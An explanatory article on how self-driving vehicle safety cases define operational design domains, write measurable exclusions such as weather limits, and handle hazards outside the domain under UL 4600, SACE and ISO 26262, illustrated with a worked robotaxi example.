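# Operational design domain exclusions in self-driving vehicle safety cases

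## What an operational design domain does in a safety case

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions, such as certain roads, speeds, weather and hours, for which engineers design a self-driving vehicle. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. Nobody can show that a vehicle is safe everywhere, so developers first define the ODD and then argue that the vehicle is acceptably safe within it. A condition outside the ODD is called an exclusion. Exclusions keep the argument small enough to write and check, but they can also hide risk, because a vehicle may encounter an excluded condition anyway.

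Regulators are starting to ask for these arguments. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted a regulation for fully driverless systems that is built around a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers will have to demonstrate that their systems pose no unreasonable risk (UN News, 2026). The regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and the draft counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months.

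### The automated driving system and its domain

Most of the field's vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021), published by SAE International, an engineering standards body. J3016 sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Levels 1 and 2, a person still drives, with help in steering, speed or both, and must supervise throughout. From Level 3 up, the hardware and software do all the driving and are together called an automated driving system (ADS). A Level 3 system still needs a person who can take over after an alert, while a Level 4 system must be able to bring the vehicle to a stop without anyone taking over. A Level 5 system would drive in all conditions in which humans can, so only Level 3 and Level 4 ADSs have a limited operational design domain.

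SAE International's J3016 defines the ODD as the operating conditions in which a system, or one feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". These can include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent. One example is a vehicle that operates only on a military base, only in daylight and at no more than 25 mph. Another is a truck that carries parts by day from a sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away, on prescribed roads. This wording comes from the April 2021 edition. The current edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), was published in September and includes a note that it "is not a safety standard", since it defines terms without specifying how safe a vehicle has to be.

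Under the J3016 definition, which uses the word "designed", an ODD records the conditions in which engineers intended the vehicle to operate. The safety case has to show that the vehicle is actually safe in those conditions. ASAM, a body that writes standards for vehicle simulation and testing, describes the ODD more loosely as an environment in which a vehicle "can drive safely". That description is convenient, but it assumes the safety that the safety case is meant to establish.

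The operational domain is the set of conditions the vehicle actually meets, whether or not anyone designed it for them. Developers choose the ODD, but they have far less control over the operational domain. Although they can decide where and when to send vehicles out, fog can still settle on the truck's route from the port halfway through a delivery. Much of the trouble with exclusions comes from reading a statement about the ODD as if it described the operational domain.

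### Claim, argument and evidence

*The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) quotes the definition of a safety case in UL 4600, a 2020 safety standard for autonomous vehicles that also has a rule on exclusions. A safety case must give a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" argument that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". The idea began outside the car industry, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) gives the same definition for defence projects.

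Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety case templates for the British defence research laboratory Dstl, divide a safety case into claims, evidence and arguments. Claims are assertions about properties of the system, evidence is the factual material that supports them, such as test results, and arguments are the reasoning that connects the two. Safety case writers usually have to split a broad claim like "the system is adequately safe" into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to support directly with evidence. A claim asserted without justification becomes an assumption.

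A small invented example shows the parts at work. Suppose a company runs driverless taxis, and its safety case contains this claim: at up to 40 km/h, on dry or wet streets, the taxi stops before it reaches a pedestrian who is standing on a crossing. The evidence is a set of test records. In them the ADS always detects the pedestrian from at least 30 metres away, starts to brake half a second later, and on wet asphalt slows at 6 metres per second squared. The argument is a piece of school physics. The distance a vehicle needs in order to stop is

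d = vt + v²/2a

where v is its speed, t the delay before braking and a the deceleration. At 40 km/h, which is 11.1 metres per second, the taxi covers 5.6 metres before it starts to brake and 10.3 metres while braking. It needs about 16 metres and has 30, so the claim holds. (A real case would also have to deal with worn tyres, hills, and pedestrians who step out late.)

On snow the deceleration might fall to 2 metres per second squared. The same sum then gives about 36 metres, and the taxi hits the pedestrian. This does not refute the safety case, because it contains no claim about snow. The phrase "in a given environment" permits that omission. Wagner and Carlan offer a template for a whole vehicle in which the top claim is that the autonomous driver is safe enough to operate "in the considered operational design domain". Every claim beneath it has the same limit. Putting snow outside the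 ODD therefore removes the need to prove that the taxi can give ordinary service on snow.

Limiting a safety case to certain conditions is not suspicious in itself. A lift maker shows that a lift is safe with eight people aboard, without trying to show that it is safe with thirty. But a sign stating the limit does not keep a ninth person out, so lift makers also fit a sensor that stops an overloaded lift from moving.

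### A trip on which it begins to snow

The taxi company offers no service in snow. One evening the forecast is for rain, and a taxi sets off with a passenger, travelling at 40 km/h. Ten minutes later the rain turns to snow, which begins to settle.

A hazard is a situation that can lead to harm. Here, the taxi is travelling too fast to stop for a pedestrian, since it now needs 36 metres and can count on seeing only 30. Snow is the condition that causes this hazard. It helps to distinguish the condition from the hazard because ice, wet leaves or spilled diesel can cause the same hazard, and an ODD that names only snow would miss them.

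Exposure is how often, or for how long, vehicles are in a situation where a given hazard can cause harm. For this taxi, it lasts from the moment the snow settles until the vehicle has slowed enough to stop in time. If that takes six minutes and the company has 200 taxis out, one snowfall produces 20 vehicle-hours of exposure, and four such evenings in a winter produce 80. The no-snow policy keeps exposure far below what it would be if the fleet worked through the night, but does not eliminate it.

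An ODD exit happens when a vehicle encounters conditions outside its ODD. Sometimes the vehicle has moved, for instance by turning onto an excluded road. This taxi is on a street it uses every day, and the weather has changed. The exact moment of exit is less clear. SAE International notes that some conditions, such as bad weather, can change rapidly, and that a transient change is not necessarily an exit, because the ADS determines when a change calls for a response. J3016 gives the example of a highway feature that requires visible lane lines. The feature continues through a short faded stretch with the help of its map or the vehicle in front, but prompts the human to take over if the lines stay faded for longer. By the same reasoning, a few snowflakes need not end the taxi's trip. This is sensible, since a taxi that pulled over at every flurry would cause hazards of its own, but it also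 means that the software determines the edge of the ODD in practice.

When the ADS determines that it cannot continue, it begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings the vehicle to a stable stop. J3016 calls the response as a whole "fallback", and GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139 (GTR)* lists a change to a UN text that would replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". SAE International accepts that an ADS may operate temporarily outside its ODD during this process. A taxi that never offers rides in snow could therefore be driving in snow, with a passenger, while it looks for somewhere to stop.

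With 30 metres of reliable detection, the stopping formula limits the taxi to 36 km/h. If falling snow cuts detection to 15 metres, the limit drops to about 24 km/h. An engineer can program those limits only after studying how the taxi's sensors and brakes perform in snow, a condition the company excluded from the operational design domain.

The manoeuvre ends in a minimal risk condition, which J3016 defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip "cannot or should not be continued". The vehicle can stop in its current lane, move out of traffic first, or return to a depot. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) called the term ambiguous and explained it as where a vehicle stops and what it does while stopped. The definition requires only a reduction in risk, so a vehicle can meet it while substantial risk remains. A taxi stopped in a live lane,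 for example, no longer threatens the pedestrian, but its passenger is still at risk from drivers coming up behind on the same slippery road.

### A decision about use and a claim about the world

A company that decides not to offer service in snow can carry out that decision by refusing bookings and keeping its taxis in the depot when the forecast is bad. The decision does not establish that snow hazards need no analysis. That claim is true only if the taxis never meet snow or if any resulting harm would be too small or too unlikely to matter, and no decision by the company makes either condition true.

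Excluding a condition and setting a hazard aside are easy to confuse because both can be described as "snow is outside the ODD". Excluding a condition means placing it outside the ODD. Setting a hazard aside means not analysing it further in the safety case, on the grounds that it arises only outside the ODD. The taxi company has excluded snow. If its engineers then delete every snow hazard from their list, they have also set those hazards aside, and they need a further reason for doing so.

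Engineers sometimes have a good reason not to work on snow, such as when a city has no snowfall on record. But the weather records justify that decision, and would justify it just as well if the ODD did not mention snow.

Wagner and Carlan call an argument in a safety case valid if its premises give enough confidence in the conclusion, and sound if the premises are also true. One premise of the stopping argument above is "The taxi is on a dry or wet street". When snow settles, the argument is still valid, but the premise is false and no longer supports the conclusion. Unless someone has shown that the premise will stay true, or that the taxi copes when it fails, it is what Bloomfield and colleagues call an assumption. They list untreated hazards among the reasons to doubt a safety case. Such a doubt means that readers of the case do not know whether the taxi is dangerous.

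Excluding snow leaves a developer with much less to prove, even though its engineers still have to study snow. To offer service in snow, the company would have to show that its taxis can work whole nights in it, at useful speeds, among sliding drivers and pedestrians. If it excludes snow, it has to show only that a taxi will detect the snow and stop safely within a few minutes.

### Why authors exclude conditions, and what they then have to show

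One reason to exclude conditions is that the vehicle has technical limits. Hawkins's *Defining the operating environment*, part of the University of York's guidance on assuring autonomous systems, gives the example of cameras that work poorly in bright, low-angle sunlight. Water or ice can also greatly increase a vehicle's stopping distance.

Other exclusions exist because the developer lacks evidence that the vehicle is safe in those conditions. A vehicle may handle fog well, for example, but its developer may have too few test miles in fog to show it. Hawkins notes that developers who cannot demonstrate enough safety within the conditions they first defined may have to restrict those conditions further. They can remove such an exclusion once they have the evidence.

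Many developers also deliberately start with a narrow ODD. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) describes Level 3 systems in Germany that at first worked only in good weather, on approved motorways and at up to 60 km/h. Mercedes-Benz later raised the limit for its Drive Pilot system to 95 km/h. Manufacturers are cautious partly because they are liable for the driving while a Level 3 system is active. However, buyers paid €6,000 to €7,000 for systems that regularly switched themselves off, and S&P Global expected Mercedes-Benz to drop Drive Pilot from two updated models in 2026. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to widen an ODD, sometimes before the safety evidence is ready.

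Whatever the reason for the limits, Hawkins starts from the position that a road vehicle's safety needs assurance under all conditions, even if it can drive itself in only some of them. Once developers have defined the limits, they have three duties. They must show:

- that the vehicle operates safely by itself within the defined conditions;
- that it detects when those conditions no longer hold;
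- that it then reaches a safe state, either by handing control back to a human driver or by reaching a minimal risk condition.

The taxi company's argument about stopping on dry and wet streets is part of the first duty. The other two duties concern snow. The company needs a runtime monitor, which checks during the trip whether conditions are still inside the ODD, and evidence that the monitor recognises settled snow soon enough. Because no driver is aboard to take over, the company also needs evidence that the taxi can then find a place to stop and reach it at a speed that suits the road.

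All of this assumes that somebody thought of snow. Hawkins warns that if developers leave an important condition out of the ODD description, the assurance process may miss it, leading to hazardous situations that nobody anticipated. Published taxonomies of road and weather conditions help developers check for gaps, but none guarantees completeness. The taxi company explicitly excluded snow, so its engineers know the monitor has to detect it. If nobody listed smoke, the monitor has no limit for it, and the taxi will drive into smoke at normal speed unless another limit, such as minimum visibility, happens to cover it.

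## Writing the domain so that its edge can be checked

The taxi company's exclusion of snow at least names a condition. With a looser exclusion, such as "no severe weather", two engineers might disagree about whether a taxi may set off in the rain. A runtime monitor cannot apply that phrase, because it can only compare a measured value with a limit. A developer who wants to show that a vehicle detects an ODD exit therefore has to start by writing the ODD in measurable terms.

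### The standard lists of conditions

Developers can start from a published taxonomy, a list of conditions in groups and subgroups. Khastgir (2020), in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, sorted the conditions that matter to a self-driving vehicle into three groups:

- scenery, meaning everything that stays in place, such as road types, lanes, junctions, tunnels, roadworks and the road surface;
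- environmental conditions, which cover weather, airborne particles such as smoke, lighting, and radio and satellite connections;
- dynamic elements, meaning traffic, pedestrians and animals, together with the speed of the vehicle itself.

BSI, the British standards body, published this list in 2020 as PAS 1883. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), better known as ISO 34503, keeps the same three groups. BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025) is a guide to applying the ISO standard, and BSI has withdrawn PAS 1883.

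The grouping matters for anyone who wants to exclude bad weather. Rain is an environmental condition, but water on the ground counts as scenery because it is part of the road surface. Khastgir lists wet roads, standing water and flooded roadways separately under scenery. Standing water tends to collect in dips, while a road floods when water arrives faster than the drains can remove it. An exclusion that covers only rain therefore misses a street that floods an hour after the rain stops, or one that floods in clear weather because a water main bursts.

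ISO requires whoever writes an ODD to give an objective measurement for every attribute. It also keeps a rule from PAS 1883 that an attribute named at a high level includes everything beneath it. If a developer writes that the vehicle can handle "rain", the ODD also covers cloudbursts. If the vehicle can handle only light rain, the ODD has to state the limit, which ISO puts at 2.5 millimetres per hour.

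Developers can use ASAM's OpenODD standard to write such statements in files that software can read. According to ASAM, the files can be spreadsheets or YAML, a plain-text data format, and the same structure can describe the conditions around a vehicle at a given moment. A monitor can then compare the two descriptions item by item. In the concept paper that preceded the standard, ASAM required the language to place every situation either inside or outside the ODD. One draft notation expresses a limit as "SUITABLE Motorway EXCEPT WHEN Rain". The concept paper also includes an example in which a vehicle's file is compared with a city's. The vehicle may not drive itself in that city because the city has cyclists, fog and snow, none of which the vehicle can handle.

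A machine-readable limit may still be wrong. ASAM's concept paper illustrates adding a new term by defining "too cold" as below 20°C in one draft notation and below −20°C in the other. Both definitions are well formed, so software that checks only the grammar would accept either. Another example defines heavy rain as more than 5 mm/h with drops more than 1 mm across, so a downpour of small drops would not count as heavy.

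### Permissive and restrictive lists

A permissive list names the conditions a vehicle must avoid and allows everything else, while a restrictive list names the conditions in which it may drive and bars everything else. ASAM warns that the names are easy to mix up, since "motorways are allowed" sounds permissive but belongs on a restrictive list. The choice of list matters most for conditions nobody thought of, which a permissive list allows and a restrictive list bars.

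Suppose that the taxi company's permissive list bars snow, ice, fog and heavy rain. One clear afternoon a water main bursts and covers a street. No barred condition is present, so nothing on the list keeps the taxi out. On a restrictive list that allows only dry streets and streets wet from light or moderate rain, the same street is outside the ODD, although nobody had burst mains in mind. Connected Places Catapult's *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2020), written for a British project on test scenarios, sets out how the answer also depends on the vocabulary from which the list takes its terms. Applied to the burst main, its scheme gives these results:

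| Treatment of water on the road | Permissive list | Restrictive list |
|---|---|---|
| The vocabulary has no term for it | Undefined | Outside the ODD |
| The vocabulary has a term, but the list does not use it | Inside the ODD | Outside the ODD |
| The list names it | Outside the ODD | Inside the ODD |

A permissive ODD can also expand when terms are added to its vocabulary. In ASAM's example, someone adds "cloudburst" to a rainfall scale, and every permissive ODD that uses the scale then includes cloudbursts unless its author excludes them. A restrictive ODD excludes the new condition by default. Connected Places Catapult points out that engineers who use the ODD to select test scenarios will then leave that condition out, so nobody tests the vehicle against something it may well meet. The Catapult proposes tying each ODD to one version of the vocabulary and showing the author every change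 of meaning when the ODD moves to a newer version.

ASAM recommends the restrictive form as the overall default. This is the right choice for a safety case because an author who forgets a condition makes no claim about it. It also fits SAE International's definition, since engineers are unlikely to have designed a vehicle "specifically" for something they did not foresee.

However, a restrictive list can become permissive without anyone noticing. Under ISO's rules, if an ODD includes a zone, everything inside that zone is part of the ODD unless the author explicitly excludes it. If the taxi company writes only "allowed: the city centre", its ODD also includes any street there with a burst water main.

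A restrictive list also doesn't, by itself, help the taxi detect the water. On the flooded street, the monitor reads no rain, good visibility, a permitted road and a permitted speed. Every reading is on the list, so the taxi drives on, as it would have under the permissive list. For the restrictive rule to work during a trip, the list needs a condition that the taxi can confirm, such as "the road surface ahead is visible and free of deep water". Engineers then have to decide what depth counts as deep and how the taxi would measure it.

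### Rewriting "no severe weather"

A checkable limit has four parts: a quantity to measure, a threshold, a sensor or other data source that supplies the value, and a time within which the monitor must detect that the value has crossed the threshold. Without a quantity, people can disagree about what the limit means, and without a threshold, each engineer chooses their own. If no source supplies the value, the vehicle cannot tell whether it is within the limit. If no detection time is set, the monitor may detect the crossing correctly but only after the vehicle is already in danger.

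Even a careful example can omit some of these. Khastgir includes a sample ODD from an off-road trial at Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London. Its checklist allows standing water in "small depths only", without giving a figure. The prose version allows standing water and drops the depth restriction. It also permits rain of up to 10 mm/h without stating the averaging period or area, although the taxonomy requires both.

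The taxi company can make "no severe weather" checkable by replacing it with measurable limits. Its engineers first identify how severe weather affects the taxi. Rain wets the road and interferes with sensors, fog and spray shorten the distance at which the taxi detects a pedestrian, and water collects on the road. The engineers therefore set limits on rain rate, visibility and standing water. All the limits that follow are illustrative.

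Khastgir offers rainfall bands that a developer may adopt: light rain is below 2.5 mm/h, moderate rain runs up to 7.6, heavy rain up to 50 and violent rain up to 100, with cloudbursts beyond that. Suppose the company has test records for only light and moderate rain. Its evidence supports a threshold of 7.6 mm/h, but the threshold needs an averaging period to be meaningful. Nine minutes of rain at 2 mm/h and one minute at 58 mm/h average 7.6 mm/h, so a taxi could drive through a minute of violent rain without exceeding a limit based on a ten-minute average. The engineers therefore choose a one-minute average. They measure the rain with a sensor on the taxi, because rainfall can vary over tens of metres and the nearest weather station may be across town.

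Visibility needs more care, because the everyday meaning of the word refers to human eyes. Khastgir recommends the meteorological optical range, which is the distance over which air reduces a beam of light from a standard lamp to 5% of its original strength. In uniform fog with an optical range of V metres, the share of that light that crosses a distance of d metres is

T = 0.05^(d/V)

The safety argument depends on the taxi detecting a pedestrian 30 metres away. With an optical range of 100 metres, 41% of the light travels that distance, and with 200 metres, 64% does. Only tests can show whether the taxi's cameras still detect a pedestrian at 41%, and the result may differ for its laser scanner because the loss depends on the wavelength. The company sets the limit at an optical range of 200 metres.

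The company could instead set the limit by effect, requiring that the taxi can detect a pedestrian at 30 metres, whatever is in the air. Connected Places Catapult discusses both approaches for weather in general. A limit by effect is closer to the safety argument and covers smoke or a dirty lens, but dispatchers cannot look it up in a forecast. The company can use the optical range to decide whether to send taxis out and the detection distance to decide whether they should carry on.

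The data source can force a change in the limit itself, as it does for standing water. The company could set a depth limit of, say, 5 centimetres, but the surface of muddy water gives little sign of its depth on camera. Unless the company can measure depth in some other way, it has to use something the taxi can detect, such as how far the water extends along the taxi's path. It settles on 2 metres. This limit can miss a deep hole under a short puddle, and it would also stop the taxi unnecessarily for a long film of water one millimetre deep.

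The time limit for each condition depends on the danger it poses. At 40 km/h the taxi covers about 670 metres while its rain sensor completes a one-minute average. The company may accept that delay if its visibility check detects reduced visibility, the more urgent effect of a downpour, within seconds. Standing water requires a faster response. If the taxi can first recognise water 30 metres ahead and needs 16 metres to stop on a wet street, the monitor has to produce a result before the taxi covers the remaining 14 metres, which takes about 1.3 seconds.

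"No severe weather" has now become a restrictive rule under which the taxi may drive only while all three of these statements are true:

| Quantity | Illustrative limit | Source | Time to detect a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain rate, averaged over one minute | At most 7.6 mm/h | Rain sensor on the taxi | 60 seconds |
| Meteorological optical range | At least 200 m | Cameras viewing mapped landmarks at known distances | 5 seconds |
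| Length of continuous water along the taxi's path | At most 2 m | Cameras and laser scanner | 1 second, from at least 30 m away |

If a sensor stops reporting, nobody can confirm that the condition it measures is within its limit, so the taxi has to treat the loss as an ODD exit. The company may also need to consider the three limits in combination. Khastgir advises developers to consider combinations of weather, giving the example of a vehicle that may travel at 70 mph in the dry but only 40 mph in rain. Rain at 7 mm/h and an optical range of 210 metres are each within the taxi's limits, but the company may have no evidence covering both at once. It could lower the speed limit to 25 km/h whenever two readings are close to their thresholds.

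Some limits are unsuitable even with all four parts. Connected Places Catapult proposes that an ODD for a Level 4 vehicle should contain only conditions that someone can predict before the vehicle commits to entering them. It gives the example of an unreasonable ODD that includes multi-lane highways but excludes being overtaken. A taxi company can forecast rain and, less reliably, fog, but not a burst water main. By this standard, a vehicle on city streets must be able to handle sudden flooding, whatever its ODD excludes.

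### Conditions that nobody wrote down

The rewritten limit covers only the three effects of weather that the engineers thought of. In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, Koopman and Fratrik draw on their experience with a variety of autonomous vehicle projects to list factors that developers overlook. Some are physical, like washed-out bridges, downed power lines and low-flying aircraft. Others are changes in rules, such as lanes that reverse direction at certain hours or temporary traffic rules during a hurricane evacuation. They also list police stops, street festivals, funeral processions and out-of-date maps. Koopman and Fratrik note that some vehicle has to be the first to find an obstacle, even if the fleet shares a constantly updated map.

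They sort these factors under four headings: the ODD, the objects and events the vehicle must respond to, the manoeuvres it makes, and the faults it must manage. They list floods as objects, among the temporary obstacles, whereas in PAS 1883 a flooded roadway is a road surface condition and therefore part of the ODD. Neither choice is wrong, but if a company divides its work along these lines, two teams can each assume that the other is dealing with floods.

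Twenty conditions that can each be present or absent produce more than a million combinations, and Koopman and Fratrik ask developers either to handle each combination or to declare it outside the intended operation. They caution against dismissing any as unlikely. A fleet of 200 taxis that each make 20 trips a day will meet a combination that occurs on one trip in 100,000 about every 25 days. They expect their own list of conditions to be incomplete, but a developer who checks an ODD against it will not miss a problem that others had already found.

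A longer list would not close every gap, because people and learned software categorise the world differently. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, argue that engineers describe an ODD in human categories such as fog, junctions and cyclists, while a neural network responds to patterns in arrays of numbers. They show a photograph in which a widely used object detector labelled street art on a building as a bus. They also cite the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a test vehicle killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. Its software repeatedly changed its classification of her and lost track of her path each time.

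If Ryan and McDermid are right, a taxi can comply fully with its weather rule and still be in conditions its perception software cannot handle, such as a dry, sunny street with a mural that confuses it. Conversely, the software may work in fog that a human driver could not handle. They propose that engineers probe the trained model to find out where it works, translate the result into terms that safety analysts can use, and then build better monitors for the gaps. This would draw on existing research into out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs unlike the training data. They would retrain the model only where a gap is dangerous and there is no better remedy.

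They propose the idea in a position paper, without an experiment, and are unsure how feasible it is. One mislabelled photograph and one crash show that the mismatch exists, but not how often it matters. Even so, the argument gives developers a reason to prefer limits defined by effect where possible. Checking whether the taxi detects a known landmark at a known distance tests the perception software directly, whereas a rain sensor measures only the weather.

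### Deriving the domain from data

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, try to avoid the dependence on human foresight by building the ODD from records of operation. Each record is a point whose coordinates are measured conditions, such as speed and altitude for an aircraft. Around each point the method places a score that equals 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance, along a bell curve. It then combines the scores for any new condition x:

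α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

where α₁ to α_N are the scores from the N recorded points. If only two points are near enough to matter, with scores of 0.5 and 0.4, the combined score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.7. The condition is inside the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, developers hold back some of the records and decide what share of acceptable conditions they are willing to exclude by mistake. They can also supply points that they know to be outside, and the method narrows the nearby curves until the score at each of those points is very low.

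Christensen and colleagues tested this method on artificial shapes and on two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, one for vertical and one for horizontal manoeuvres. They already knew the true ODD for each aircraft system, so they could check the results. More than 99% of the test conditions that the method placed inside the ODD belonged there, compared with 79% for the vertical system and 74% for the horizontal one if every condition had been accepted. But with thresholds set to exclude one acceptable record in ten, the method recognised only 59% of the conditions inside the vertical system's ODD and 46% of those inside the horizontal system's. The recorded flights did not cover large parts of either domain.

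The method also handles gaps in the data. Christensen and colleagues removed a region from the vertical system's records and compared their method with a convex hull, the tightest shape without dents that encloses all the points. The hull wrongly accepted 55% of test points from the missing region. The new method accepted 4%, and about 0.5% when it was also given examples from that region labelled as outside the domain.

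These are good results for a method that has to be conservative, but the resulting ODD is much smaller than it needs to be. A taxi company using it would stop many taxis in safe conditions. The test samples also came from the same processes as the recorded data, so the tests do not show how the method performs when conditions change after launch.

Christensen and colleagues acknowledge a deeper limit, which is that the method shows where a system has operated but not whether operating there was safe. If taxis had driven through shallow floods a few hundred times and been lucky, the derived ODD would include shallow floods. They therefore want experts to keep specifying exclusions, and they offer the derived ODD as one piece of evidence within a larger safety case.

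People also still choose what to record. If the taxi company's data has columns for rain, visibility and speed but none for water on the road, a trip through water from a burst main has the same recorded values as a trip down a dry street, and the method will place it inside the ODD.

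## Deciding which hazards may be set aside

The taxi company's rewritten weather rule allows service only when rainfall is no more than 7.6 mm/h. Its engineers have a list of hazards that arise in heavier rain and must now decide which still need analysis. They cannot decide this from the ODD alone, because heavy rain can start during a trip that began in dry weather.

The main standards and guidance all allow developers to exclude difficult conditions. They differ on what developers must then show, and on whether any hazard can be left out of the safety case entirely.

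### The duty that comes with an exclusion

UL 4600, the safety standard for autonomous vehicles, has the most explicit rule. According to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, each clause is a requirement followed by "prompt elements", which are topics that safety case authors have to consider. In the scope statement of the current edition, UL (2023) asks authors to argue that the risk is acceptable despite each prompt element, but does not ask for full service in every situation. UL expects that in many cases they will write an ODD that excludes the troublesome elements. They must then argue that each exclusion "does not itself result in unacceptable RISK".

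Excluding a condition can create new risks, which the safety case must also cover. If a company excludes snow, its self-driving taxis will stop when they meet snow, sometimes in a live lane, and the safety case has to cover those stops as well as the slippery road. A safety case may skip a topic only if it does not apply to the vehicle, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by one of the standard's principal contributors.

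In one of UL's examples, the ODD excludes unpaved roads without lane markings. The argument for this exclusion is that the vehicle's map and a geofence (a virtual boundary that the vehicle may not cross) keep it off all such roads. Because roads change, the argument also includes the claim that the company quickly identifies roads being repaved, which have temporarily lost their markings but still carry traffic.

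A developer who read the exclusion of unpaved roads literally might leave out a street under repair, because most people would not call it an unpaved road. It belongs in the argument because the vehicle faces the same difficulty there. The time taken to close the street to taxis also matters. Suppose a crew strips a street at nine in the morning and the taxi company closes it on the map at noon. If four taxis an hour use the street, twelve will have driven onto it by then, and the safety case needs to explain what those twelve do. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, mention a real incident in which a robotaxi drove through a construction zone and got stuck in wet concrete.

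In UL's snow example, the ODD excludes snow, but the safety case still covers it because snow may fall without a forecast during a trip. The first argument is that the vehicle can end the trip by stopping in its lane despite the snow. The second, supported by evidence, is that snow is so infrequent in the deployment area that the extra risk from occasional in-lane stops is acceptable.

Both steps are necessary. The rarity of snow offsets the danger of stopping in a lane, but under UL it does not excuse a vehicle that cannot stop. Evidence that snow is rare applies only to one place, so a company that expands to a snowier city has to make the argument again with new figures. Calling snow "occasional" can also understate the risk, because one snowfall reaches every taxi in the city at about the same time, and 200 lane stops on one evening may obstruct far more traffic than 200 spread over a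 year.

UL's third relevant example is a fire scene. A crowd has spilled into the street, among fire hoses, falling debris, small explosions and dead traffic signals, and injured people at the exits are calling for driverless taxis to take them to hospital. UL says this situation is in scope. A vehicle parking in a farm field, among cows and hay bales, is in scope only if the field is within the ODD. UL probably sets no such condition for the fire scene because a company can keep its taxis out of farm fields but can't rule out a building fire on the streets they use.

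The company may refuse pickups at fires, even of injured people, although fires are in scope. It then has to argue that neither the refusal nor whatever its taxis do when they come upon a fire creates an unacceptable risk. UL does not assume that a vehicle's surroundings are orderly, so a safety case that does not cover unstructured environments, such as the scene of a fire, has to disclaim them specifically. This applies even when the ODD is restrictive, meaning that it bars whatever it does not list.

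The weak point of UL's rule is the word "unacceptable". UL's standard does not address how much risk society should accept, and Koopman and Widen note that the creator of the safety case has to define "safe". A company that defines it loosely could satisfy the rule with a weak argument, but it would still have to put that argument in writing, where an assessor can challenge it.

### Safety outside the stated conditions

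UL's duty applies to each exclusion, so it depends on somebody having listed the condition. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) start instead with a claim about the system's overall safety in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*. The guidance, which the University of York first issued in 2022, covers robots, ships and medical devices as well as cars. Its safety case begins with the claim that a system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. It then splits this into two claims, that the system is safe within its defined operating context and that it remains sufficiently safe outside it. The guidance devotes a whole stage of work, on out-of-context operation, to the second claim.

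Hawkins and colleagues list six ways in which a system can end up operating autonomously outside its domain:

- the conditions change suddenly, without warning;
- the system fails to recognise the boundary;
- the boundary is badly defined, ambiguous or has moved;
- the system recognises the boundary too late;
- the system recognises the boundary but cannot hand over control, so carrying on is the safest option;
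- the system takes too long to leave autonomous mode.

A flash flood is one example of a sudden change that can take a car outside its operational design domain (ODD). The ODD excludes floods because the car cannot handle them, but the car cannot anticipate or avoid this one. The other causes of ODD exits have little to do with how often the environment becomes hazardous. A vague boundary or a slow sensor can put a taxi outside its ODD in ordinary drizzle, so a company cannot use weather records alone to show that exits are rare.

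Engineers first describe the environment outside the domain, for instance in a table that compares conditions on either side of the boundary. They use this description to work out what scenarios an exit could lead to, then analyse which of them are hazardous, together with people who know the place. Hawkins and colleagues observe that in many cases the outside is not very different from the inside. The taxi company therefore only needs to describe what changes for its taxis when the rain gets heavier or turns to snow, rather than account for all possible weather.

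Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that the description will be incomplete, because engineers can analyse only what they can imagine. They also observe that passengers and other road users often bear the risk of a driverless car's mistakes, while the engineers who build it judge whether that risk is acceptable. They ask developers to document and communicate the basis for that judgement. This does not give road users a say, but it makes it harder for a company to quietly leave out an awkward hazard.

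The York guidance sets no cut-off below which engineers may stop analysing a scenario, so developers often turn to an older standard for vehicle electronics to find one.

### When a situation is too improbable to analyse

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), better known as ISO 26262, deals with hazards that arise when a vehicle's electrical or electronic systems malfunction. Part 3 of the standard explains how to rate them. Engineers combine each hazard with an operational situation, such as braking on a wet road, and give the combination three scores:

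- severity, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries);
- exposure, from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability);
- controllability, from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

ISO supplies a table that turns the scores into a safety integrity level from A to D, where D brings the strictest requirements. For scores of 1 and above, the table amounts to a sum:

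S + E + C = 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A

A lower total requires only ordinary quality management. If a taxi's brakes fail in everyday traffic, the scores might be S3, E4 and C3, which gives D. Each step from E4 down to E1 is a tenfold drop in probability, so the same failure in a situation a hundred times rarer would score E2 and give B.

Engineers may assign E0 to a situation suggested during the analysis that they consider incredible. They then explore it no further, but must record a rationale for leaving it out. ISO's example is "force majeure", a legal term for events beyond anyone's control that commonly covers natural disasters such as earthquakes and floods. A company might conclude that it can exclude floods by rating them E0 and citing force majeure.

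Several of ISO's other rules limit that shortcut. When a score is in reasonable doubt, engineers must choose the higher one. They must estimate exposure from a representative sample of situations in the target market, so a flood rated "incredible" in a desert town may be ordinary on a flood plain. They must also identify and validate the assumptions behind each rating, even when the hazard received no integrity level.

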